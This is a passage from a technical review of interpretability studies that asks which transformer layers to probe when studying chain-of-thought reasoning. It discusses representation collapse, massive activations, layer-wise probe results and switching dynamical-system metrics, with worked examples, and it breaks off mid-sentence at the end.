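Abrahao used ordinary text and measured no reasoning traces, instruction-tuned models or reasoning models. States may vary less in a chain of thought than in an encyclopedia article, because many tokens in a chain of thought are nearly certain, such as the digits of a number the model is copying.

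### Meanings that draw together while predictions move apart

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, followed single words with two meanings through the layers. They placed a word such as "mouse" in one sentence about a cat and another about computer equipment, and compared its hidden states. Their measure was cosine distance, which is 0 when two vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. They tested roughly 160 pairs of sentences for words with unrelated meanings and 90 for words with related ones. For the unrelated meanings, the typical distances were:

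| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

In all three models, the two states were furthest apart in the middle layers and came closer again later. Over the same layers, the logit lens predictions for the two sentences kept moving apart and differed most in the late layers.

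To test whether the remaining difference mattered, Scott and colleagues copied the word's state from one sentence into the other and let the model finish its computation. When they copied it in the early layers, 23% to 34% of the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the source sentence, compared with 66% to 79% in the middle layers and 95% to 97% in the late layers. So the late states still determine the output, although they look more alike.

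The figure for the late layers is almost guaranteed by the method, because once the last layer's output at a position is replaced, the prediction there is computed from the replacement. The figure for the middle layers is more informative, because there the copied state had to outweigh the information that attention kept adding from the rest of the sentence.

Some of the distance may not reflect meaning either. One published pair is "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". In the first sentence, the state at "bank" can depend only on "The bank", because "river" comes later. Scott and colleagues found that reordering the words of a sentence produced much smaller distances than their pairs did, but that control doesn't remove this problem.

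This result is closest to clustering among the four kinds of collapse, but it supports only a mild version of it. The late distance in Llama is the same as the early one. In Qwen the distance rises again in the last layer, and in GPT-2 the distance between the two sets of logits never shrinks. The difference that survives in the late layers also changes the next token, so it should survive even if the argument for collapse is right. The study doesn't test whether anything else about the word's meaning survives.

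### Do probes get worse at the end?

Probe decline is the most practical of the four questions for choosing a layer. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) probed the first five tokens of real chains of thought for the final answer. Accuracy was highest in layers between the middle and the last. For further analysis, the study used layer 48 of 64 in one model and layer 21 of 28 in another, both at a relative depth of 0.75. This supports some decline at the very end, but it puts the best layer well past the middle.

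The size of the decline probably depends on the property being probed. In Chrabąszcz and colleagues' layer-by-layer results, the last layer scored only slightly below the best one.

*Controlling Logical Collapse in LLMs via Algebraic Ontology Projection over F₂* (Miyashita, 2026) reports larger drops. Miyashita trained a small network to turn the hidden states of concepts into binary strings, so that comparing two strings shows whether one concept is a kind of the other, as an eagle is a kind of bird. The training set had 42 relations and the test set had 15 new pairs. Miyashita tested five models, each with and without a prompt about formal classification, for a total of ten conditions.

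According to the paper's text, final-layer accuracy was more than 10 percentage points below the peak in seven of the ten conditions. The paper's table shows a drop that large in only four. Accuracy fell by 7 points in a fifth condition and did not fall in the other five, which include all four conditions with Gemma 2 models. The table's "peak" column may explain part of the discrepancy, because it gives accuracy at the layer that scored best on a different measure, and accuracy may be higher at another layer.

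With 15 test pairs, each pair accounts for 6.7 percentage points of accuracy. The four larger drops therefore reflect two more errors in three conditions and four more in the other. In half of the conditions, there was little accuracy to lose, because even the peak was at or below the 60% that a probe would score by always answering yes.

The largest drop, from 87% to 60%, was in mpnet, which embeds whole sentences and does not generate text one token at a time. Preparation for the next token therefore can't explain its decline. The study is weak evidence that logical relations become harder to read in some models' last layers. It provides no evidence about the cause, and it tested isolated concepts rather than steps of reasoning.

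### A collapse that depends on the probe

One comparison does involve a reasoning model. *Hyperbolic Geometry of Reasoning*, a short paper for a 2026 ICLR workshop, probed DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on long chains of thought, and the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It used 1,000 artificial logic problems that take one to five steps to solve. Each probe mapped a hidden state to a point in a five-dimensional space and was trained to make the distance between two points approximate the difference in the number of steps.

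One version of the probe used ordinary Euclidean space, and the other used hyperbolic space. Room in hyperbolic space grows exponentially with distance from the centre, so it suits branching trees. *What Hyperbolic Geometry Reveals About How LLMs Reason* reports the rank correlation between predicted and true distances, where 1 is a perfect ordering.

In the reasoning model, the Euclidean probe scored about 0.97 from layer 8 to layer 21 of 28. It then fell to 0.84 at layer 23, recovered to 0.91 at layer 25 and dropped to 0.49 at layer 27. In the instruction-tuned model, the same probe still scored 0.96 at layer 27. The hyperbolic probe scored 0.97 at layer 27 in both models.

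Probe performance drops sharply in the reasoning model, but the information was still in its late states, because a different small probe recovered it. If the researcher had tried only the Euclidean probe, layer 27 would have looked nearly useless.

It is less clear why the Euclidean probe failed. The number of steps is a single quantity, so Euclidean space can easily represent it along a straight line. The author concludes that the layout of the model's states must favour the hyperbolic probe. But the lengths of the states also became much more variable at that layer, which could have made the Euclidean probe harder to train.

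The same work measured loss of rank using the participation ratio, $1/\sum_i q_i^2$ for variance shares $q_i$, which is another estimate of how many directions the states effectively use. Between layers 25 and 27, the ratio fell by 43% in the reasoning model, from 45.5 to 25.8. In the instruction-tuned model it fell by 29%, to 43.1, and the Euclidean probe kept working. The last layers therefore compressed the states in both models, but the reasoning model's states were already effectively using fewer than 50 of their 3,584 possible directions at layer 25, where the Euclidean probe still scored 0.91.

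A second experiment makes the hyperbolic probe look less dependable. At layer 27, the probe scored 0.87 when it read only words such as "Wait" and "Therefore", 0.47 when it read the last token, and 0.39 when it averaged over all tokens. The choice of tokens mattered about as much at that layer as the choice of geometry.

The study tests only two models, both quantized to 4 bits, on problems that follow fixed templates. DeepSeek also built its model from a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, so the two models differ in more than training on chains of thought. Still, this is the only result here that shows a late decline in a reasoning model but not in a comparable ordinary one, so it is worth repeating with more models.

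### What happens at the full stop?

The evidence for clustering is the weakest, although clustering is the kind of collapse that the usual argument mentions. Clustering programs always return groups, even when the data has none. Abrahao compared the token categories with clouds of random points that had the same overall shape as the hidden states but no linguistic structure. The real categories were only 1.1 to 1.75 times as separated as the random clouds. This is a strict comparison, because the random clouds keep some of the shape that the real categories create, but the result shows how easily a plot of late states could suggest a few clusters that aren't there.

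Harrasse and colleagues also report a result that fits poorly with a late collapse. They sort reasoning steps into a few recurring patterns of change, and shuffling which step belongs to which pattern hurts their predictions more in later layers.

None of these studies covers the positions where Harrasse and colleagues read their models, the ends of sentences in a chain of thought. The argument for collapse may be strongest there, because the token after a full stop is usually a line break or one of a fairly small set of openers such as "So", "Now" or "Wait", and very different steps often share the same one. Abrahao's average over all positions in Wikipedia articles could hide a collapse at these tokens.

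A direct test would take little compute. A researcher would take the states at the ends of sentences in a reasoning model's own traces and group those for which the model gives nearly the same next-token probabilities. Within each group, the researcher would test whether a probe can distinguish kinds of reasoning step at a middle layer and at the last layer. If the last layer collapses in the way that matters for studying reasoning, the probe should work at the middle layer and fail at the last.

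## Do middle layers hold better representations, and of what?

So far, the case for probing middle layers has rested on problems with the early and late layers. The best-known evidence that middle layers are better in their own right comes from text embeddings. A text embedding is a single vector that represents a whole text rather than one token, so software can group or search texts by comparing their vectors.

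### Thirty-two tasks without reasoning

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) scored embeddings from every layer of several language models on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark. The tasks involve classifying texts, grouping similar ones and ranking them by relevance. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which are decoder-only transformers; BERT, an older kind of transformer in which each token can also attend to the tokens after it; and Mamba, which replaces attention with a running memory.

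In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway through the model.

Finding some layer that outscores the last one is weak evidence that earlier layers hold better representations. In a 24-layer model, even if all layers were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, at least one of the other 23 would outscore the last layer 96% of the time. The size of the gains and the consistent position of the best layers are better evidence that the advantage is real.

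None of these tasks requires reasoning, though, and a good embedding may ignore differences that matter for studying reasoning. A search engine should give "Three boxes of 12 make 36 eggs" and "Three boxes of 12 make 35 eggs" almost the same vector, but a probe for correct steps has to tell them apart.

Skean and colleagues also compared five image models. Accuracy at recognising objects rose until the last layer in four of them: one trained on labeled images, two trained to fill in hidden patches, and one trained to give similar outputs for altered copies of an image. The fifth, AIM, learns to predict the next patch of an image from the earlier ones, as a language model predicts the next token, and its accuracy peaked in intermediate layers. The researchers conclude that this autoregressive training produces the intermediate peak, whatever the type of data.

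That conclusion rests on one image model, and the language results only partly fit it. BERT is not autoregressive, yet its intermediate layers also outperform its last layer. Autoregressive training may strengthen the pattern, but it isn't required for it.

A comparison of Qwen2.5-Math with the general Qwen2.5 model is more relevant to reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math had extra training on mathematics and chains of thought. The hidden states of its tokens were more spread out within a prompt, by the entropy measure described below, and the amount of spread varied less between prompts. Skean and colleagues suggest that training on chains of thought leads a model to keep more of the context. The comparison can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of the extra mathematics, and it doesn't test whether the additional spread helps the model reason.

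### The best layers can be the least diverse

Prompt entropy, the measure of spread in that comparison, applies the matrix-based entropy from the previous section to the hidden states of all tokens in one prompt. In Pythia models it dips in the middle layers, and the dip is deeper in larger models and later in training. BERT's entropy stays high across all layers, and Mamba's curve is flatter than Pythia's.

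This is awkward for anyone who prefers middle layers because their states are more diverse. By prompt entropy, the layers with the best embeddings in an autoregressive transformer are among the least diverse in the model. (Harrasse and colleagues measure diversity differently, by how many patterns of change are in use, so their own curve could still peak in the middle.)

Low entropy doesn't reliably indicate a good layer either. Skean and colleagues read the deeper dip in entropy in larger Pythia models as a sign that these models distil useful features better, but they also read the higher entropy of Qwen2.5-Math as a benefit. They examined two versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had retrained to produce better embeddings, and found higher entropy than the original in one and lower entropy in the other. The paper reports a strong association between entropy and task scores across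 the layers of Pythia 410M, but it uses distance correlation, which has no sign and so doesn't show whether higher entropy goes with better or worse scores.

### One very long vector

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, traced the dip to "massive activations", a few extremely large values in the hidden states of particular tokens. The token most affected is usually the first, a special marker that many models place before the text. Its vector becomes 1,000 to 10,000 times longer within the first few layers and stays long through the middle of the network.

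Let $M$ be the squared length of that vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and let $c = M/R$. Let $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, be the share of $R$ that lies along the same line as the long vector. The largest squared singular value equals the most that the states can add up to along any one direction. Along the long vector's own direction they add up to $M + \alpha R$, and over all directions they add up to $M + R$. The top direction's share of the total is therefore at least

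$$\frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R} = \frac{c + \alpha}{c + 1}$$

Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens whose vectors are all at right angles to one another. The first token's vector has length 1,000, and the other 99 have length 1. Then $c$ is about 10,100, and the top direction's share is 0.9999. The entropy is 0.0015, which corresponds to 1.0015 directions. Removing the first token leaves the other 99 vectors unchanged but raises the entropy to 4.6, which corresponds to 99 directions.

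Subtracting the average state doesn't help here, because it shortens the long vector by only 1%. The first token has to be left out.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured six models from five families on 7,500 GSM8K problems. Entropy fell at the layers where the first token's vector grew longer, with an average correlation of −0.9 between the two changes. When they blocked the first layer's feed-forward update to the first token in Llama 3 8B, entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the vector grows in several stages, and they had to block all of them to remove the drop in entropy.

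This explanation fits a result from Skean and colleagues, who found only mild compression in the raw outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts, but a sharp drop in entropy once the model had added those outputs to the running vector. A huge value stored in the running vector would have that effect. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations appear abruptly in a single layer, then keep a stable direction and reduce the diversity of the states.

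Massive activations often occur alongside attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a large share of attention while carrying little information. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues treat the sinks and the dip as two effects of the same cause. But *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) shows that rearranging the normalisation steps can suppress massive activations while leaving the sinks in place.

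The dip also extends well beyond the middle layers, typically running from about 20% to 85% of depth. In Llama 3 8B, the first token's vector is very long in almost every layer. In the last layers, the other tokens' vectors lengthen until the first token's vector is less than ten times as long as theirs, and entropy rises. By this measure, the representations expand at the end of the network rather than collapse.

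Neither the fall nor the rise is much evidence about the positions that studies of reasoning usually read. A study that reads only the ends of sentences excludes the opening marker, but it could still have a smaller version of the problem, because massive activations also occur on delimiters, which include full stops. It's worth checking the vectors' lengths before computing their spread.

### Does compression explain the good embeddings?

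Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues repeated the 32 embedding tasks on a wider set of decoder-only models, and layers between 25% and 75% of depth beat early and late ones by 10% to 20%. They argue that compression helps by discarding irrelevant detail and leaving useful features in a few directions, where a linear classifier can find them more easily.

One problem with this explanation is that a single long vector can produce the dip while every other token keeps all its detail. The intervention experiments measured entropy, attention and vector length, so they show what causes the dip but not that embeddings get worse without it. BERT also has good intermediate layers without a strong dip, which counts against the explanation. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) provides further evidence against it, reporting that the low-entropy layers do not have the best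 embeddings. In that study, embeddings separate texts cleanly by meaning, with fewer errors due to shared words, only in later layers where entropy has begun to rise.

*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026), which studies how models choose among candidate answers, provides some evidence on the other side. In Pythia 2.8B and Qwen2.5 7B, forcing the states into fewer directions at the most compressed layer disrupted the final layer's comparison of the candidates more than doing so three layers earlier or later. So the compressed region contributes to later computation, although the experiment doesn't identify which layers or directions matter.

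Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used two readouts on the same multiple-choice science questions. Linear probes did best between 25% and 75% of depth and then got worse, while the model's own answer, read through the logit lens, barely improved until about halfway and then kept improving up to the last layer. The best layer therefore depends on whether the researcher wants to classify the question or follow the model's answer.

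### A survey of 25 models

How a study combines tokens can move the peak from one end of the model to the other. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) probed every layer of 25 models on 13 datasets. The tasks were classifying single texts and pairs of texts, rating how similar two sentences are, and answering multiple-choice questions.

With mean pooling, which averages the states of all tokens, the best layer was in the first third of the model in 61.1% of runs. With only the CLS token, a special token that many encoders use to summarise a text, the best layer was late in 66.8% of runs. The best layer also depended on the task. For classification of single texts, it was in the first third in 42.2% of runs. For tasks with two texts, it was more often in the middle or late layers, and for multiple-choice questions it was not concentrated in any region.

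Batra and colleagues explain that an average can pick up evidence from individual words before the model has combined them, whereas the CLS token depends on later layers to gather information from the rest of the text. The full stop at the end of a reasoning step similarly depends on later layers. Studies that read sentence ends may therefore find later peaks than studies that average over tokens, but the survey didn't test reasoning steps.

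The gains were small on average. Across 383 comparisons with encoder models, the best layer beat the last by 3.0 percentage points, and even this is a little flattering, because the researchers identified the best layer from the same scores. The last layer was itself the best in 23.5% of comparisons and among the top three in 38.9%. (The same paper proposes a way to choose a layer without any labels.)

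These percentages come mostly from encoders. All 25 models have between 66 and 581 million parameters, and just four are decoder-only transformers: GPT-2, GPT-Neo 125M, Pythia 70M and Qwen2.5 0.5B. Batra and colleagues tested those four only on multiple-choice questions. The survey is good evidence against a universal best layer, but it can't show which layer is best for reasoning in a model with 8 billion parameters.

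### Rules that survive a change of words

Three studies from 2026 use larger decoder-only models and targets closer to reasoning. The simplest target is a repetition rule such as ABBA, which "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" both follow even though they share no words.

In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used six four-word patterns of this kind and two vocabularies with no shared words. Each text contained two complete examples of a pattern and the first three words of a third example. They trained a linear probe to identify the pattern in texts from one vocabulary and tested it on texts from the other, where chance accuracy was one in six. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the probe was most accurate in the middle layers. A probe for the last visible word did worse over roughly the same range.

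The change of vocabulary makes this a strong test, because a probe that had memorised words would fail on the second set. But the test was small, with only 20 texts for each pattern in each vocabulary. The probe also read only the update that a layer adds at the last position, $h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell$, rather than the whole hidden state. The result therefore shows where the model adds information about the rule, which may not be the best layer to read it from. If layer 15 adds the pattern to the hidden state and no later layer removes it, a probe on the updates will peak at layer 15, but a probe on the hidden state could do just as well at layer 25.

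Zhang, Shen and colleagues also compared whole hidden states by measuring whether texts with similar hidden states in one vocabulary had counterparts with similar hidden states in the other. This agreement was also higher in the middle layers. However, the test mixed three-word and four-word patterns, so some of the agreement could come from text length.

They also collected last-position states while the model worked on 50 GSM8K problems, and used the distances between near neighbours to estimate how many dimensions the states vary in locally. This estimate also fell in the middle layers, and the opening marker can't have caused the drop because they never read its state. So low diversity in the middle layers is not always an artefact of one long vector, which makes it even harder to defend "middle layers are more diverse" as a general reason.

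The same analyses on four more models gave less clear results. A related measure, which identifies attention heads that combine information from several sources, pointed to a fairly early region in Qwen3 4B, alternating layers in Llama 3.1 8B, and a broad, noisy region in a Gemma 3 model. The researchers count all of these as the same pattern because they require only that the region lie away from the outermost layers. In a 32-layer model, layers 10 and 22 would both meet that requirement.

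### Which statements depend on which?

Zhong, He and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Think with DAGs*, provide the most direct evidence about reasoning. They used logic puzzles that come with a full proof. In one of them, Fiona is cold, and the rules establish in turn that Fiona is green, young, smart, red and finally nice. "Fiona is green" supports "Fiona is nice" directly, because anyone green and red is nice, but it also supports it through the longer chain. The proof is therefore a graph rather than a single line. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a set of points joined by arrows that never form a loop.)

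The researchers gave the model the facts and rules of a puzzle followed by one statement from the proof, and averaged the hidden states over that statement's tokens. The model saw no worked solution and had written nothing yet. Linear probes then predicted how far along the proof the statement was, how many steps separated two statements, and whether one directly supported the other. In Qwen3-14B, all three predictions were best around layer 25 of 40, a relative depth of 0.63. They improved quickly in the early layers and got slightly worse in the final ones.

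Three controls make the result more convincing. A probe given the statement without the facts and rules did much worse, and its score was nearly flat across the layers. A classifier based only on which words occur did worse still. Shuffling the labels reduced performance almost to chance, so the probes were not simply flexible enough to fit any labels.

The controls leave one simpler cue in place. Unlike the conclusions, the starting facts appear word for word in the puzzle. A probe could therefore tell the two apart even if the model only detected the repetition and worked out none of the proof. This could explain part of the score, but it would not help to put several conclusions in the right order.

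The peak at layer 25 also combines targets that peak at different layers. A statement's position in the proof was easiest to read from earlier layers if it came near the start, and from later layers if it came near the end. Direct links that skip over several steps became readable at later layers than links between neighbouring steps. In one puzzle that Zhong and colleagues show in detail, the probes recovered five of the six true links at layer 22. At layer 28 they missed the longest link, and at layers 34 and 40 they still recovered the rough order of the statements but added more false links.

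The other models that Zhong and colleagues tested, including three reasoning models, also peaked in intermediate layers. A further experiment suggests that the structure matters to the model's answers. The researchers let Qwen3-4B start reasoning on puzzles it had previously got wrong, then nudged its states at layer 21 towards the true proof graph. With up to three nudges, correct answers rose from 47 to 73 out of 363 attempts. On puzzles it had previously got right, the number of correct answers barely changed. The experiment compared these nudges only with no nudge, so it doesn't show how much a random nudge of the same size would have helped.

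### What happens after a wrong step?

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, studied how a model responds to a mistake in its own chain of thought. They took chains that had led Gemma 2 9B to a correct answer, altered one step, removed the steps after it and let the model continue. The model could carry the error through to a wrong answer, correct it, or continue as though the altered step weren't there. They call the last outcome bypass, because the model reaches the right answer without relying on the altered step.

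The probes read three positions together: just before, at and just after the altered step. Accuracy peaked at 86.2% for error propagation (layer 28 of 42), 79.4% for bypass (layer 10) and 75.3% for telling all three reactions apart (layer 23).

These accuracies overstate how well the probes perform. The model carried the error through in only 28% of the full set of continuations, so a probe that always predicted "no error propagation" would be right 72% of the time. The bypass probe was 12 percentage points more accurate than always giving the most common answer, and the three-way probe was 8 points more accurate.

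The labels are a further weakness, since most came from another language model. When Jia and Mu tested the bypass probe against 198 human labels, it was right 66.7% of the time, compared with 60.6% for always answering "bypass". The three-way probe was 99.9% accurate on an earlier set of labels based partly on keywords, but its accuracy fell to 75.0% with better labels and the same hidden states.

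The probes may also have picked up the type of task. On a set of problems about geometric shapes, the model carried the error through 97% of the time, compared with 16% on a set about sarcasm. A probe that recognised geometry problems could therefore predict error propagation quite well without detecting anything about the altered step. Jia and Mu kept all continuations of a question together in either the training or the test data, but different questions from the same task could still appear in both.

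### Where the peaks fall

| Target | Model | Tokens read | Best relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract rule | Qwen3 8B | Last token, update only | Middle region, no single layer |
| Position, distance and links in a proof | Qwen3 14B | Average over one statement | 0.63 |
| Error propagation | Gemma 2 9B | Three positions around the altered step | 0.67 |
| Type of reaction to the error | Gemma 2 9B | Three positions around the altered step | 0.55 |
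| Bypass | Gemma 2 9B | Three positions around the altered step | 0.24 |

The three Gemma results use the same model and positions, but the best layer ranges from a quarter to two thirds of the way up, depending on the target. The target's own effect is probably smaller than that range. Bypass accuracy stayed close to 80% from layer 10 to layer 25, so layer 10 was only slightly better than the later layers. The best layer also depends on the kind of probe. The 86.2% peak for error propagation came from a small nonlinear network, while the linear probe for the same target ranked examples best at layer 22, a relative depth of 0.52.

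Harrasse and colleagues read layers at relative depths of 0.58 to 0.71, and the peaks for proof structure and error propagation both fall in that range. These peaks support their choice better than the embedding results do, which concern a different kind of information and point to a layer nearer the halfway mark. The support is still indirect, because neither peak was measured at the ends of a model's own sentences, where Harrasse and colleagues take their states.

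Middle layers may also have only a modest advantage over late ones. For proof structure, the best-controlled of these targets, scores are highest across a broad band of layers and decline only mildly after it. A researcher who probed Qwen3-14B at layer 30 instead of layer 25 would probably get only slightly lower scores on average, and might get higher ones on the statements that come last in a proof.

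## How do curves of diversity and persistence across depth pick out a layer?

Harrasse and colleagues defend their choice of layer without the labels that the probes in the previous sections all needed, such as whether a step is correct or which statement supports another. They track how the hidden state changes from one sentence of a chain of thought to the next, sort the changes into a few recurring patterns, and measure how many patterns the model uses and how long each lasts. They repeat the analysis across the depth of the model and look for layers where the results are clear and stable.

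### From sentences to a path

The study compares base models with reasoning models trained from them. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B are each paired with a version trained on chains of thought from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. A fourth pair, Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B, is larger.

The questions come from four datasets: 7,473 from GSM8K, 500 from MATH, 800 from SVAMP (short arithmetic word problems) and 4,000 from MMLU-Pro (hard multiple-choice questions on many subjects). Each model writes out its reasoning, which a program splits into sentences at the punctuation. The researchers keep one layer's hidden state at the last token of each sentence, so a chain of 30 sentences becomes a path of 30 points in a space with thousands of dimensions.

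That is too many dimensions for the next stage, so Harrasse and colleagues compress each state with CEBRA, a method that Schneider, Lee and Mathis (2022), in *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioral and neural analysis*, developed for recordings of animals' brain cells. A small neural network, the encoder, turns each hidden state into a short vector $z$ of length one. It learns from pairs. Neighbouring sentences in the same chain are positive pairs, and the encoder should give them similar vectors. Sentences that are far apart in a chain, or that come from different problems, are negative pairs and should get dissimilar vectors. For a sentence with vector $z_t$, a neighbour $z_+$ and a set of negatives $z_-$, training lowers

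$$-\log \frac{e^{z_t \cdot z_+/\tau}}{e^{z_t \cdot z_+/\tau} + \sum_{-} e^{z_t \cdot z_-/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply similarity counts. With $\tau = 0.5$, a neighbour at similarity 0.9 and one negative at 0.1 give a loss of 0.18. If the negative were also at 0.9, the loss would be 0.69.

Training on neighbours in time can reveal variables that the encoder was not given. Schneider and colleagues applied CEBRA to brain recordings from rats running along a track. The result of training on time alone closely resembled the result of training on the rat's position. Position changes gradually, so moments close in time are also close in space. The encoder will pick up anything else that changes gradually, which in a chain of thought could be the stage of the reasoning, the topic, or how much text the model has written.

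Because of this encoding step, the study's measure of diversity is quite different from effective rank. Encoding can enlarge a faint difference between hidden states if that difference helps distinguish neighbouring states from unrelated ones. Late states could therefore lose most of their spread and still show several distinct patterns.

### A few simple rules and a hidden switch

The next stage describes the path with a switching dynamical system. Linderman, Blei and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, explain the idea as breaking a complicated series into simple pieces that recur. At each step the system is in one of $K$ regimes, and each regime has its own rule for the next point:

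$$z_{t+1} = A_{s_t} z_t + b_{s_t} + \text{noise}$$

Here $s_t$ is the regime at step $t$, $A$ is a matrix and $b$ is an offset. The noise is Gaussian, and its size and shape depend on the regime. A table of transition probabilities governs the switching:

$$P(s_{t+1} = j \mid s_t = i) = T_{ij}$$

Suppose the vector were a single number, and the rule were $0.8z$ in regime 1 and $0.8z + 0.2$ in regime 2. From 0.5, the next point would be about 0.4 in regime 1 and 0.6 in regime 2. A path that stays in regime 1 drifts towards 0, and one that stays in regime 2 drifts towards 1. An observer who sees only the numbers can work out the regimes from the direction of drift. (Since the encoder's vectors are known and only the regimes are hidden, statisticians would call this an autoregressive hidden Markov model.)

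Linderman and colleagues point out that in the standard version of the model, the next regime depends only on the current regime, not on the path's current position. A language model that starts checking its work whenever it reaches an answer would break that assumption. The length of a stay in a regime also has to follow a geometric distribution, so the most common length is one sentence whatever the chance of staying. If that chance is 0.8 at every step, for example, the average stay is $1/(1-0.8) = 5$ sentences, but stays of one sentence are still the most common.

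Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, had already fitted a similar system to final-layer states at the ends of sentences. They compressed the states with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the data varies most, and forty directions held about half of the variance. A system with four regimes then explained 68% of the variance in the next state on chains not used for fitting, compared with 51% for a single linear rule. They discarded transitions in which the state barely moved, which may have made the fit look better than it was. Even so, the final layer had enough structure for this kind of analysis in the eight models tested, most of which were ordinary chat models.

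Harrasse and colleagues fit their system by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two calculations. Starting from a guess at the rules, the program computes the probability of each regime at each sentence, using the whole chain before and after it. It then re-estimates the transition table and refits each regime's rule by weighted regression. A sentence with a 90% probability of regime 2 therefore counts mostly towards that regime's rule. After 50 rounds, the program assigns each sentence its most probable regime, producing a sequence such as 1111222333.

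### How many regimes?

More regimes always allow a closer fit, so the researchers need a reason to stop adding them. They choose the $K$ with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

$$\text{BIC} = -2 \log(\text{likelihood}) + (\text{number of parameters}) \times \log N$$

where $N$ is the number of observations. For vectors with $d$ numbers, the model has

$$K(K-1) + K\left(d^2 + d + \tfrac{d(d+1)}{2}\right)$$

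parameters. If $d$ is 8, going from four regimes to five adds 116 of them. With 40,000 sentences, the fifth regime then has to raise the log-likelihood by about 615, which is only 0.015 per sentence. The required gain per sentence shrinks further as the data grows. Reasoning models usually write longer chains than base models, so this favours more regimes in reasoning models. A comparison between layers of one model doesn't have that problem, because every layer has the same sentences.

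BIC has a poor record with hidden Markov models. *Improved order selection method for hidden Markov models* (2024) explains that these models violate BIC's assumptions and that BIC tends to add states to make up for structure the model lacks. *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models* (2017) tested this on simulated data with two true states. When the fitted model had the right form, BIC picked two states in all 100 runs. In six of the seven scenarios where the simulation departed slightly from that form, BIC picked too many states in most runs. In one of those six, only the pattern of how long the simulation stayed in each state differed, and BIC picked three states every time.

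Chains of thought surely depart from the model in several of these ways, so a high $K$ at a layer may mean either that the transformer goes through many kinds of step there or that linear rules describe the layer badly.

### Four numbers from one sequence

Four metrics summarise the regimes at each layer. Take the ten-sentence sequence 1111222333.

**Persistence** is the share of transitions that stay in the same regime:

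$$\text{persistence} = \frac{\text{number of } t \text{ with } s_{t+1} = s_t}{T-1}$$

where $T$ is the number of sentences. Nine transitions link the ten sentences, and two of them switch, so persistence is 7/9, or 0.78.

The **effective number of states** measures how many regimes are in real use. If $\pi_k$ is the share of sentences in regime $k$,

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k \pi_k \ln \pi_k\Big)$$

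The shares here are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Their entropy is 1.089, which gives 2.97 effective states, just under the three that equal shares would give.

The other two metrics use the transition table. Regime 1 has four outgoing transitions, three to itself and one to regime 2. Regime 2 has two to itself and one to regime 3, and regime 3 has only transitions to itself:

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.67 & 0.33 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

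**TVD**, the mean total variation distance, measures how far each row is from random switching, in which every regime would be equally likely to come next:

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \left| T_{ij} - \frac{1}{K} \right|$$

The three rows give 0.42, 0.33 and 0.67, so TVD is 0.47.

The **spectral gap** is $1 - |\lambda_2|$, where $\lambda_2$ is the eigenvalue of the table with the second-largest absolute value. The smaller the gap, the longer the starting regime influences later sentences. The eigenvalues here are 1, 0.75 and 0.67, so the gap is 0.25, and this influence shrinks by roughly a quarter with each sentence.

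Now compare two other sequences of the same length:

| Sequence | Persistence | Effective states | TVD | Spectral gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1111222333 | 0.78 | 2.97 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 1111111112 | 0.89 | 1.38 | undefined | undefined |
| 1231231231 | 0 | 2.97 | 0.67 | 0 |

The sequence 1111111112 has the highest persistence and almost no structure. It stays in regime 1 because there is hardly anything else in it. If its ten sentences were shuffled at random, persistence would still average 0.80, while for 1111222333 it would fall to 0.27. A layer whose states had collapsed into one dominant group could therefore score very well on persistence, which is why it has to be read together with the effective number of states. (TVD and the gap are undefined because the sequence never leaves regime 2, so that row of the table is empty. Real estimates pool thousands of sentences.)

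The sequence 1231231231 switches regime at every step, but its switching is perfectly predictable, so it has the highest TVD and the smallest gap in the table. Harrasse and colleagues interpret a small gap as a sign of persistent regimes, but this interpretation doesn't hold for a strict cycle.

The researchers also measure persistence in more than one way. Besides the share of transitions, they report the average of the diagonal entries of $T$, which gives each regime equal weight however rarely the model uses it, and the average length of an unbroken run, in sentences. For the sequence 1111222333, these averages are 0.81 and 3.3 sentences.

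Some values the paper reports as the effective number of states may instead be $K$ itself. Several values in its final-layer tables are exactly 2.00 or 3.00 with no variation between repeated runs. Under the formula, that would require every run to use the regimes perfectly evenly.

### How much do the four metrics overlap?

In the worked example, the average of the diagonal entries is 0.81, and subtracting 1/3 gives 0.47, which is the TVD. This is no coincidence. The total variation distance of a row equals the sum of its excesses over $1/K$. If the only entry above $1/K$ is the one for staying put, then

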